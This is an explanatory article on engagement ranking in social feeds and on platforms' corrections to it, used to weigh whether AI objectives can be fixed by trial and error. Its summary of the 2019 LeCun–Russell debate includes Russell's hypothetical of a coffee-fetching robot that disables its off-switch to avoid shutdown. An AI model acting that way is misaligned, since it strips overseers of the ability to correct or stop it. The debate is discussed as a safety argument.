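# Corrections to engagement ranking on social platforms as a test of whether AI objectives can be fixed by trial and error

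## What is engagement ranking, and why are its corrections cited in debates about AI?

Engagement ranking orders posts or videos on a social platform mainly by how likely each user is to engage with them, which can mean clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Older feeds mostly showed the newest posts first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter (now X) and Reddit among the platforms that have switched to ranking by predicted engagement, Instagram and Twitter in 2016 and Reddit as late as 2021. The paper came out of a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, so much of its evidence comes from insiders' reports, supported by leaked or published documents where those exist.

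Platforms use engagement as a measurable stand-in for what users and companies want. Users want to hear from friends, learn something or pass the time pleasantly, and companies want users who come back and see advertisements. A correction is a deliberate change to the ranking objective or its weights, made because the old one had bad effects. Platforms have made several. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012. Facebook reweighted its feed towards comments and shares in 2018 and later revised the new weights. In 2019 YouTube began to lower the ranking of videos that came close to breaking its rules.

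These episodes interest AI researchers because a ranking system optimizes for a stated objective at enormous scale while the people in charge revise that objective. Some researchers take the revisions as evidence for iterative fixability, the claim that people can notice an objective's failures in use and remove them through successive changes before they do unacceptable harm. Others see the same revisions as evidence that a bad objective had already reached billions of people. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell debated the two readings in 2019.

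### How a feed gets its order

In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, divided ranking into four elements: the inventory of available stories, the signals that may inform a decision, the predictions about what the user will do, and a relevancy score for each story.

The inventory is the set of items that could appear in a user's feed. On Facebook, it includes what the company calls connected content, meaning posts from friends, groups and followed pages, and recommended content from accounts the user does not follow. Meta's *Ranking and Content* explains that Facebook ranks posts because most people have more in their feed than they could browse in one session. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment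 Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The order of posts therefore largely determines which ones users see.

Signals are facts such as who posted the item, what kind of item it is and how the user has responded to similar ones. A machine-learning model uses the signals to predict the probability that the user will take each of several actions on the item. Some predictions concern inaction. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists the chance that a user will scroll past a post, and gives the post's position in the feed as one of the signals used to estimate it.

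The last step turns many predictions into one number. Platforms do this with a value model, a formula that multiplies each predicted action by a weight and adds the results:

score = w1·p(like) + w2·p(comment) + w3·p(share) + …

Here p(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and w1 is the weight the company gives to likes. The model learns the probabilities from data, while people choose or at least approve the weights.

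Consider an example with two posts and only two actions, likes and comments. A like has a weight of 1, and a comment has a weight of either 2 or 6.

| | p(like) | p(comment) | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Post A, which many people would like but hardly anyone would discuss, ranks above Post B under the lower comment weight and below it under the higher one. The order flips when the comment weight, w, passes 3, where 0.20 + 0.01w equals 0.08 + 0.05w. Only the weight has changed, while the posts, the user and the prediction model are the same. Across a whole platform, that edit moves attention from one kind of post to another. Most of the corrections at issue either change a weight in this way or add a new term to the sum.

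X's default "For You" feed is an example of engagement ranking. In August 2026 X published the feed's code, including the parameters that weight the signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates for each request, selects 50 after scoring and shows 35. To score a candidate, it estimates about sixty quantities, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report to the moderators. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the same numbers in production.

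The weights in such lists multiply the predicted chance that a given viewer will take each action. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many readers misunderstood this, and the ratio of 234 to 0.5 led to a false claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it. A large weight therefore does not by itself show that a company values an action highly, because the action's typical frequency also matters.

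Platforms usually adjust this sum further. X reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments to the weights. These include predicted answers to survey questions and quality scores, which rate an item on traits such as spam or toxicity and are the same for every viewer. "Engagement ranking" therefore describes what dominates the formula, and a real feed always uses other factors too.

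The choice of which actions to include matters as much as their weights. When Twitter first published ranking code, in 2023, Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the formula appeared to leave out dwell, the time a user pauses over a post. He approved, arguing that people pause over trashy content they would never share. The 2026 code gives each predicted second of dwell a small positive weight of 0.004.

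### Four levels at which a metric can be the objective

"Facebook maximises engagement" may mean at least four things. Cunningham and colleagues sort them by where in the company a metric does its work.

| Level | What the metric is for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall target for the company or a large team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
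| Team goal | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get its new features | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Deciding whether to release one change, after an experiment of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula | Scoring each item for each user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A company can change one level without changing the others. Suppose it removes watch time from the ranking formula but still refuses to launch any change that reduces total watch time. This rule selects for changes that keep watch time up, so after enough launches the feed may favour long viewing again, even though no term in the formula mentions it. A company may also sincerely adopt a new goal at the top that nobody has worked out how to express as a prediction about one user and one post. So when a platform announces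 that it has "stopped optimising for" something, readers need to know which level changed.

Two of the levels depend on randomised experiments, which are also the main way a platform could discover that its objective has gone wrong. As in a drug trial, the company assigns users at random to the old system or the new one and later compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. A holdout is a random group kept on the old system for longer, often for months and sometimes for years, so that the company can measure slow or cumulative effects.

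Holdouts using chronological or partly chronological feeds show that engagement ranking ordinarily gives companies what they want, which is for people to stay longer and come back more. Twitter kept a random group of users on a newest-first feed from 2016, and a 2022 analysis found that they saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day than everyone else. When Facebook gave a group a partly chronological feed, time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended, so the ten-day figure understated the eventual effect. In a separate experiment in 2020, users on a semi-chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, averaged over three months.

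The method's limits affect which failures a company is likely to catch. These experiments measure effects on viewers only. People who post respond to the ranking that most of their audience gets, so if publishers respond to a new formula by writing angrier headlines, those headlines also appear in the holdout group's feeds, and comparing the groups doesn't reveal the change. Broad outcomes such as well-being or political polarisation typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months, too little for most tests to detect. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading such null results as proof that platforms have no effect on these outcomes. Averages can also hide concentrated harm, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Experiments also miss changes in anything the company didn't decide to record.

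### Engagement as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that one optimises in place of the thing one wants. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains why platforms need one. Companies may care about revenue, contented users or even civic health, but none of these helps an algorithm decide what to show one person at one moment, because no one can reliably trace a single such decision to its long-run result. Engagement, by contrast, can be measured for every post in every feed, for example by recording whether the user clicked.

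Even the relationship between engagement and retention, meaning how far users keep coming back, is hard to measure. Platforms can run experiments to find which set of weights maximises long-term retention, but each combination needs a large group of users and a long wait, so a company can try only a few. Ordinary usage data are far more plentiful, but they mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to solve this problem. Retention is also only a proxy for whether people are better off for using the service. A correction can therefore fix a mismatch between engagement and what the company wants while leaving a mismatch between what the company wants and what users value.

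The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for monetary control. At least three different processes can make a proxy fail in this way when it is optimised, and they differ in how much harm they do.

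The mildest is plain selection. Suppose that the score of a post equals its real worth to the user plus an unrelated error, that both follow bell curves, and that both are measured from their averages. The expected worth of a post with score s is then

E[worth | score = s] = s · V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of worth and E the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a post is on average worth half of what its score suggests. Choosing the top 35 out of several thousand picks out posts whose errors happen to be large as well as posts of real worth. The user still does better than with a random selection, only less well than the numbers imply.

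The problem is worse when a feature of a post raises its score but lowers its value. Comments may be a fair sign of interest across most posts, but insults also draw comments, so a formula that selects for the highest predicted number of comments will keep turning up insults. The proxy then matches its target in the middle of the range but diverges from it at the top, where a ranking system makes its selections. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found something close to this pattern. Surveyed users were less likely than average to rate posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two percent, as "good for the world" and more likely to rate them as "bad for the world". Mark Zuckerberg had described a similar pattern in 2018, in which engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when people say afterwards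 that they disliked it.

Ranking also creates a feedback loop. Today's ranking shapes what people see and do, and what they do becomes the training data for tomorrow's ranking. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, builds a general account on this loop. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent. A system trained for predictive accuracy will therefore favour them, the loop will strengthen that bias, and across millions of users the result may be hostility or distress that no one designed. The paper does not test this framework, and its larger claims about polarisation and adolescent mental health go beyond what researchers have settled. The feedback effect, however, has good experimental support. It appeared in the MusicLab experiment,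 which Lerman describes, even without personalisation or a predictive model. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, listed in an order set by earlier downloads. Small early leads grew into large ones, different songs came out on top in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality, as the researchers measured it in a control group, poorly predicted its popularity.

YouTube before 2012 is the standard example of a proxy that people learned to exploit. It ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and thumbnails designed to attract clicks, often sexualised ones, spread across the site.

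In September and October 2024, researchers recruited 715 American users of X, matched to national quotas on ethnicity, gender and party, and recorded their feeds with a browser extension. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports the main result, which is that posts from accounts people chose to follow reflected the values they professed in a questionnaire, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify ran against those values. People mostly liked and reposted material they agreed with, but they often replied in order to quarrel. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to rely on them more than their number would suggest. The large reply weight in the 2026 code is consistent with this, although the code came out almost two years after the data were collected and the weight partly makes up for the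 rarity of replies.

The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other explanations for the pattern, and the values people profess are an imperfect guide to what they get out of a feed. Ziv Epstein, its first author, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that ranking by stated values could just echo people's tastes. Still, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set weights on the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

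These problems don't make engagement a worthless proxy. When researchers put Facebook users on a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. The normal feed also contained quality terms, so engagement ranking alone doesn't explain the difference, but the result suggests that a feed without engagement ranking would not necessarily avoid the same problems.

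### The 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted an opinion piece on Facebook that he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun and Zador argued that people overrate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

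Russell opened with a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and a button would disable the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no desire for power, because being switched off would stop it from fetching coffee. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources.

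LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way to add terms when it behaved unexpectedly. Russell replied that people build machines with misaligned objectives all the time, and his first example was maximising clicks on social media.

LeCun used the same example to argue the opposite. He wrote that AI needs "a mechanism through which objectives can be changed quickly when issues surface", and that Facebook had one. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also acted against clickbait and favoured what friends shared over what publishers posted. He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but argued that machines would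 be easier to correct than people or institutions because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.

Russell thought this story proved the opposite, since Facebook had dropped those objectives because they were wrong. LeCun had said that only a fool would put a wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. In Russell's view, capable engineers had done so with a platform that was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful" and was connected to billions of people for hours a day. He granted that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset the objective. But the replacement was presumably another fixed objective, and he said that because the system was part of a corporation built to maximise profit, "we cannot switch it off".

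LeCun, unpersuaded, wrote that "the Facebook story is unremarkable in that respect" because bad side effects emerge and people take measures against them, as happens with laws, contracts and regulations. He hoped both sides could agree that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision and people must revise them whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the real disagreement was about how likely someone was to inadvertently build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a badly designed objective that was impossible to modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, ended the thread by saying he worried that people would have less time to react to more powerful systems.

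LeCun and Russell both accepted that Facebook had used a wrong objective and later changed it. LeCun emphasized the change, while Russell emphasized that Facebook had deployed the wrong objective in the first place. Neither discussed how Facebook learned of the problem, how long it took to act, or whether the new objective worked any better, though whether LeCun was right to say "quickly" depends on the answers.

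Separating the four levels resolves some of the dispute. Facebook could and did rewrite its ranking formula, which is what LeCun's point requires. Russell's remark about profit concerns the company goal, which determines which changes survive a launch test and stays the same when the formula changes. LeCun's phrase "a criterion" doesn't make clear whether time spent had been removed only from the formula or also from the tests and team targets. Russell used "fixed" to mean that the machine treats its current objective as complete and certain until someone outside replaces it, which is compatible with platforms adjusting their weights. He favours systems that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore leave alone anything they have no clear instructions about.

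In the thread, Russell also compared badly aimed machines to polluters. Both cause what economists call externalities, meaning damage that falls outside a party's stated objective. A government can measure pollution fairly easily and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. It is much harder to put a monetary value on changes in what people prefer or believe. If he is right, the most important failures of a ranking system may also be the ones its owners measure worst, and even with the readiness to update that LeCun relied on, they would have little information to guide corrections.

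### What to ask of each correction

That an objective changed settles very little between LeCun and Russell, since both expected it to. Six questions get closer to the disagreement.

1. Who noticed the failure? It might be staff running an experiment, users, journalists, outside researchers, advertisers or a government. An engineer who sees a problem in a launch test can stop it before most users meet it. A journalist finds it afterwards, and may find only what somebody leaked.

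2. How long did the company take from the first warning to the change? The clock should start with the earliest documented warning, which may come well before the public scandal. The time for which the old objective had already been running counts as well, because people were living with its effects whether or not anyone had complained.

3. How much of the failure went away? A good answer compares the same measure in a holdout, or at least before and after. A company's own percentage may refer to one route by which people reach a post and leave out the others.

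4. What new failure appeared? Post B overtook Post A only because the weight on comments went up, and whatever else earns comments went up with it.

5. Did anyone game the fix? Publishers and advertisers need time to learn a new formula. A two-week test can end before they have begun.

6. Did the correction last? A company can reverse a change outright, or keep the term in its formula and shrink the weight until it does almost nothing. It can also let later launches wear the effect away without anyone having decided to undo it.

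## Which failures have platforms' own experiments caught?

The best evidence that trial and error can fix AI objectives comes from failures that platforms found in their own data. YouTube learned that it was recommending videos people clicked on and then abandoned, and later that it was putting tabloid material on people's homepages. Facebook learned how much clickbait would hurt it over two years. In each case, the bad content raised a headline metric in the short run, and the company accepted a drop in that metric to get rid of it.

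### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the priority was views. Engineers had set a machine-learning recommender to maximise clicks, which raised views quickly. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, which draws on a 2015 interview with Goodrow, reports that the team came to distrust this growth when staff found that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone who searched for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about it. They would then try another video, and perhaps another, and the system counted each failed attempt as a view.

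Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, drawing on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, recounts that Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to argue for watch time as the goal. YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow recalled in Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric* that the whole company had worked to raise views until then and was now going to lower them on purpose. People who had made a living from misleading videos called to say the site must be broken. By mid-May, views were 28% below their December level, according to MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012).

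How much viewers gained is harder to establish. Business Insider reports that as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. In a 2012 post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube wrote that viewing time across the site had gone up immediately. But Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, from the same period, says that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while average viewing time per video had climbed to 3.95 minutes from 2.96 a year earlier. (Business Insider gives a jump from one minute to four, which looks like a garbled report of the same one-minute gain.)

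Cunningham and colleagues say that retention rose in the long run, citing Goodrow's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. The post, YouTube's own history of its signals, confirms the 20% fall in views but gives no figure for retention. The public case therefore rests on before-and-after comparisons, mostly of watch time, which engineers had just set the ranking to increase. YouTube was also investing in longer videos and series at the time. Visits held steady despite the fall in views, which is better evidence because YouTube wasn't ranking for visits directly.

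Switching from clicks to watch time also served YouTube's commercial interests. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations for the switch in the literature and in YouTube's statements. One is that clicks favoured misleading titles and thumbnails, while watch time was a more reliable sign that people found a video worth finishing. The other is that longer sessions meant more advertising, at a time when YouTube was trying to make its advertising model work at scale. YouTube was open about the commercial motive. In its 2012 post, it noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so it had "a lot of growing to do", and it promised creators more revenue. Goodrow told Business Insider that the longer someone watches, the more advertisements YouTube can show them.

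Both accounts can be true, as Gamba and colleagues acknowledge. The correction was real for someone who wanted to see the fight, even though YouTube profited from it. But YouTube replaced a metric that had stopped serving its interests with one that served them better, so the episode doesn't show what the company does when its interests and its users' interests diverge.

Optimizing for watch time can reward viewing that people don't value. Goodrow conceded in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", and gave the example of nights when he had stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A watch-time objective counts those nights as successes. In 2026, PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reported that Beaupré, a YouTube director, said the company doesn't want to assume all time is valuable.

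### Tabloid videos and clickbait

The evidence is better for YouTube's next correction, because it includes a holdout. In 2015, according to Goodrow's 2021 post, staff noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Goodrow's account in Doerr's book, report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and was higher than in the holdout. In his post, Goodrow gives the eventual gain as 0.5% over two and a half months.

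Suppose that these figures all describe the same demotion, and that its effect changed at a steady rate between week 3 and week 11. Then

change in watch time after t weeks = −0.875% + 0.125% · t

The change would have broken even in week 7. A two-week launch test would have shown watch time down by more than 0.6%, and anyone relying on that result would have cancelled the demotion. The true curve was probably not a straight line, but the early loss and the late gain don't depend on its shape.

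The delay probably occurs because removing a tabloid video immediately loses the viewing time its clicks would have brought, while the benefit builds slowly. People who find a better homepage return only a little more often, so it takes many visits before the increase is measurable.

Facebook also found a problem with clicks, but it did so by asking a group of people to rate what they saw on the site, not by running an experiment. The ratings showed that likes, clicks, comments and shares did not fully capture which stories people valued. In April 2016, Facebook began to predict how long a user would spend reading an article after clicking on it, and added that prediction to the ranking (Fortune, 2016). YouTube had made essentially the same fix four years earlier.

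Facebook later measured the effect of such repairs by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, an arrangement it called the minimal integrity holdout. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After one month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than everyone else.

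Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year difference from Jeff Horwitz's book on Facebook, and nobody has published its size or the point at which the gain from removing the quality terms turned into a loss. If the reversal came after the six to twelve months that a team's target covers, even a patient team would have seen only the benefit of removing them. The holdout also tested the terms together, so the clickbait and ad-farm terms may have produced all of the long-run gain while others in the formula did nothing for retention, or even reduced it. A company that wanted to keep only the terms that improve retention would need a separate long test of each.

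### What made these failures detectable

In the tabloid and clickbait cases, the same people who saw the bad content later used the site less, and the company's servers recorded it. The content raised engagement but lowered retention, which the company already cared about. A long enough experiment could therefore reveal the failure in terms that every executive would accept, without anyone having to settle what users really value. LeCun's optimism looks justified for failures of this kind, because the company has the data, the means to fix the problem and a reason to do it.

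Teams may not wait for an experiment's long-run results. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that many companies tie employees' performance reviews and incentives closely to engagement metrics. A team with a half-yearly target for impressions has little incentive to pursue a gain that arrives in the second year. Industry practitioners writing for Lawfare dispute that companies care only about engagement, arguing that any firm that wants its platform to last has to look after the platform's health. Facebook's holdout partly supports them, since the company ran the test for two years and kept its quality terms despite short-run losses.

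Platforms have since got better at predicting who will come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an experiment that Pinterest ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Pinterest's engineers had linked each saved item to the user's later visits to it, and they changed the ranking to favour items that people were likely to save and return to. Return clicks on saved items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day. The published version reports a 0.1% increase in active users. Pinterest serves more than 500 million people, so even this small percentage could mean many more active users.

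Meta also surveys its users. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey question about whether a user intends to come back for similar content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports higher retention, engagement and satisfaction after the company began using survey answers to rank short videos. These methods should catch a clickbait problem sooner than Facebook's holdout did. But they still measure a ranking largely by whether people return, so they are less useful for detecting harm that keeps people coming back.

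### What tests on individual users miss

Platforms can look for harms that don't drive users away by surveying them. Meta ran a regular survey called TRIPS, which asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. In 2020 Instagram compared its users with a holdout group that had not received recent changes, and found that the changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common. Narrow questions like these seem to work best. One platform at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it quite difficult to improve users' general well-being.

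Arithmetic explains much of that difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 16/d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.05, which ranking changes seldom exceed for well-being or polarisation, needs about 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 needs 40,000. With 12 million people per group, Pinterest could detect a difference of about 0.001 standard deviations in anything its servers record. But servers don't record well-being. Someone has to ask about it, and most people don't answer surveys.

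An effect that small can still matter across a large population. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. But if well-being follows a bell curve and a ranking change lowers everyone's by that amount, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average rises from about 2.3% to 2.6%. For every 100 million users, that is roughly 280,000 more people with well-being that low.

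Instagram's experiment with hiding like counts illustrates the problem. Hiding them reduced reports of negative social comparison, the sense of coming off badly beside other people, by 2%, and had no measurable effect on well-being. One might conclude that comparison has little to do with well-being, but the test couldn't show that. Suppose that abolishing negative comparison altogether would raise average well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a large benefit. A 2% reduction would then raise it by about 0.004, and Instagram would have needed about a million survey answers in each group to notice. (Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 reweighting and found no difference in well-being.)

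The way a company releases such a change can matter more than the effect it measured. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, disclosed in a Massachusetts lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A company could therefore find a real benefit in a test but help almost nobody if it leaves the feature off by default.

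Ranking experiments also compare one version of a platform with another, so they can't detect harm common to both. Experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts avoid this by comparing life on the platform with life off it. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which builds on two such experiments, found that using Facebook lowered well-being. This is compatible with null results from ranking tests, because two feeds can be equally bad for people, or the harm may come from time spent on Facebook rather than the order of posts.

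Facebook's choice of metrics made concentrated harm even harder to see. A Law & Liberty review of Horwitz's book quotes his complaint that Facebook based its core metrics on total usage, which made it hard to distinguish healthy use from trolling, spam or compulsive scrolling.

Holdouts also miss how creators respond to a ranking change, which can happen quickly. Within months of YouTube's 2012 switch, some creators were shortening their videos and others were padding them, each group believing that the new system favoured its approach. YouTube told both groups that they were probably wrong. Years later, Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* quoted a content executive who considered 10 to 16 minutes the ideal length.

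### The 2020 election experiments

In the best-known public tests of whether ranking affects political attitudes, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote. Company censorship is therefore not a good explanation for the results.

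Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed instead of the default one for three months. One hypothesis, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation over political issues. This was the 2020 experiment in which time spent fell and untrustworthy content rose. People also saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation over issues, feelings towards the other party, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

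A companion experiment found a similar result with a different intervention. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Their feeds became more varied and more civil, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably.

Together these findings count against a strong version of the case for correction, in which a few months of engagement ranking makes a person markedly more hostile and a few months without it undoes the damage. They don't show that the ranking had nothing wrong with it, partly because the experiments could easily have missed small effects. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports a forecast, made before the results came out, that effects on every survey outcome would be 0.02 standard deviations or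 less. The experiments' standard errors were 0.01 or more, which gave them at best about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.02. One of the few effects that stood out was a fall in news knowledge of 0.035 standard deviations under the chronological feed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.061. The published abstract lists knowledge among the outcomes that didn't change significantly, probably because the team adjusted for the number of outcomes it tested.

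The rise in polarisation that people wanted to explain was also far larger than any effect that could plausibly appear in three months. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, also by Cunningham, puts the experimental effects below 0.03 standard deviations and the national rise at 1.1. An effect of 0.03 every three months would reach 1.2 in ten years if it accumulated without fading, but no one has shown that it does. Cunningham argues only that the experiments were too small to settle the question, and he thinks there are other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

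Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline, since people like its content less and see more that is untrustworthy. A null result against that baseline is therefore weak evidence of how a well-designed alternative would do. If less incivility reduced hostility and more political content increased it, the two effects could also cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Meta had emergency election measures in force for part of the period as well, so the default feed differed from its usual form.

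Turning an algorithm off may not reverse the effects it had while it was on. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* covers a 2026 study of X whose researchers suspected that early exposure to an algorithmic feed has lasting effects. If it does, an experiment on experienced users could miss them, and nearly everyone on Facebook in 2020 was an experienced user. Participants in the 2020 study were also still surrounded by friends, journalists and politicians who were adapting to the ordinary feed. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that no one can settle these doubts by running that study again. Meta is unlikely to agree to it, and Instagram's feed has been much more algorithmic since the summer of 2021.

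Outside researchers have since found a way to test alternative feeds without a platform's permission. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X before they appeared on screen. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. The others added reliable news, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged partisan stereotypes or that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. Users usually adjust to a new ranking in about half the six months the experiment lasted, so the results probably show the effect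 after users had adjusted.

Across the five alternatives, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. The alternatives had no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups shown added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The fall in hostility was only just significant at the 5% level, and hostility was one of ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and nothing had any effect, about two in five such studies would still find at least one "significant" result. However, the estimated effect was in the same direction for all five alternatives, and an earlier ten-day experiment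 on X, which ranked posts expressing partisan hostility lower, had narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because publishers would adapt to it and users would influence one another. Their experiment couldn't test this because the extension worked only on desktop computers, and its users' friends and favourite publishers were still dealing with the ordinary feed.

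With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, as one would expect if those companies had already tuned their feeds to hold attention. On X they spent 0.32 minutes a day more, and four of the five alternatives seemed to increase usage. Some of the extra time may have shifted from phones, which the extension couldn't track. If the gain is real, though, X's feed was worse both for political hostility and for keeping people on the site, and X had not found a better one through its own experiments.

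## What did Facebook's 2018 change reward, and what followed?

In January 2018 Facebook gave its News Feed teams a new goal, a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). It scored people's interactions with each other's posts, giving far more points to a substantial comment or reshare than to a like. Mark Zuckerberg said the change would be good for users' well-being, and Facebook later surveyed users to see whether it had been. The episode is a harder test of trial and error than YouTube's switch to watch time because Facebook had promised a benefit that its servers couldn't record.

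### Why Facebook made the change

Facebook had given its public reason for the change a month earlier. In *Hard Questions*, two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. Passive scrolling tended to leave people feeling worse, while talking to people they cared about tended to help. In one experiment, University of Michigan students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students told to post or talk to friends there. Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University linked messages, comments and Timeline posts with improvements in social support, depression and loneliness, and the link was stronger when people talked with close friends.

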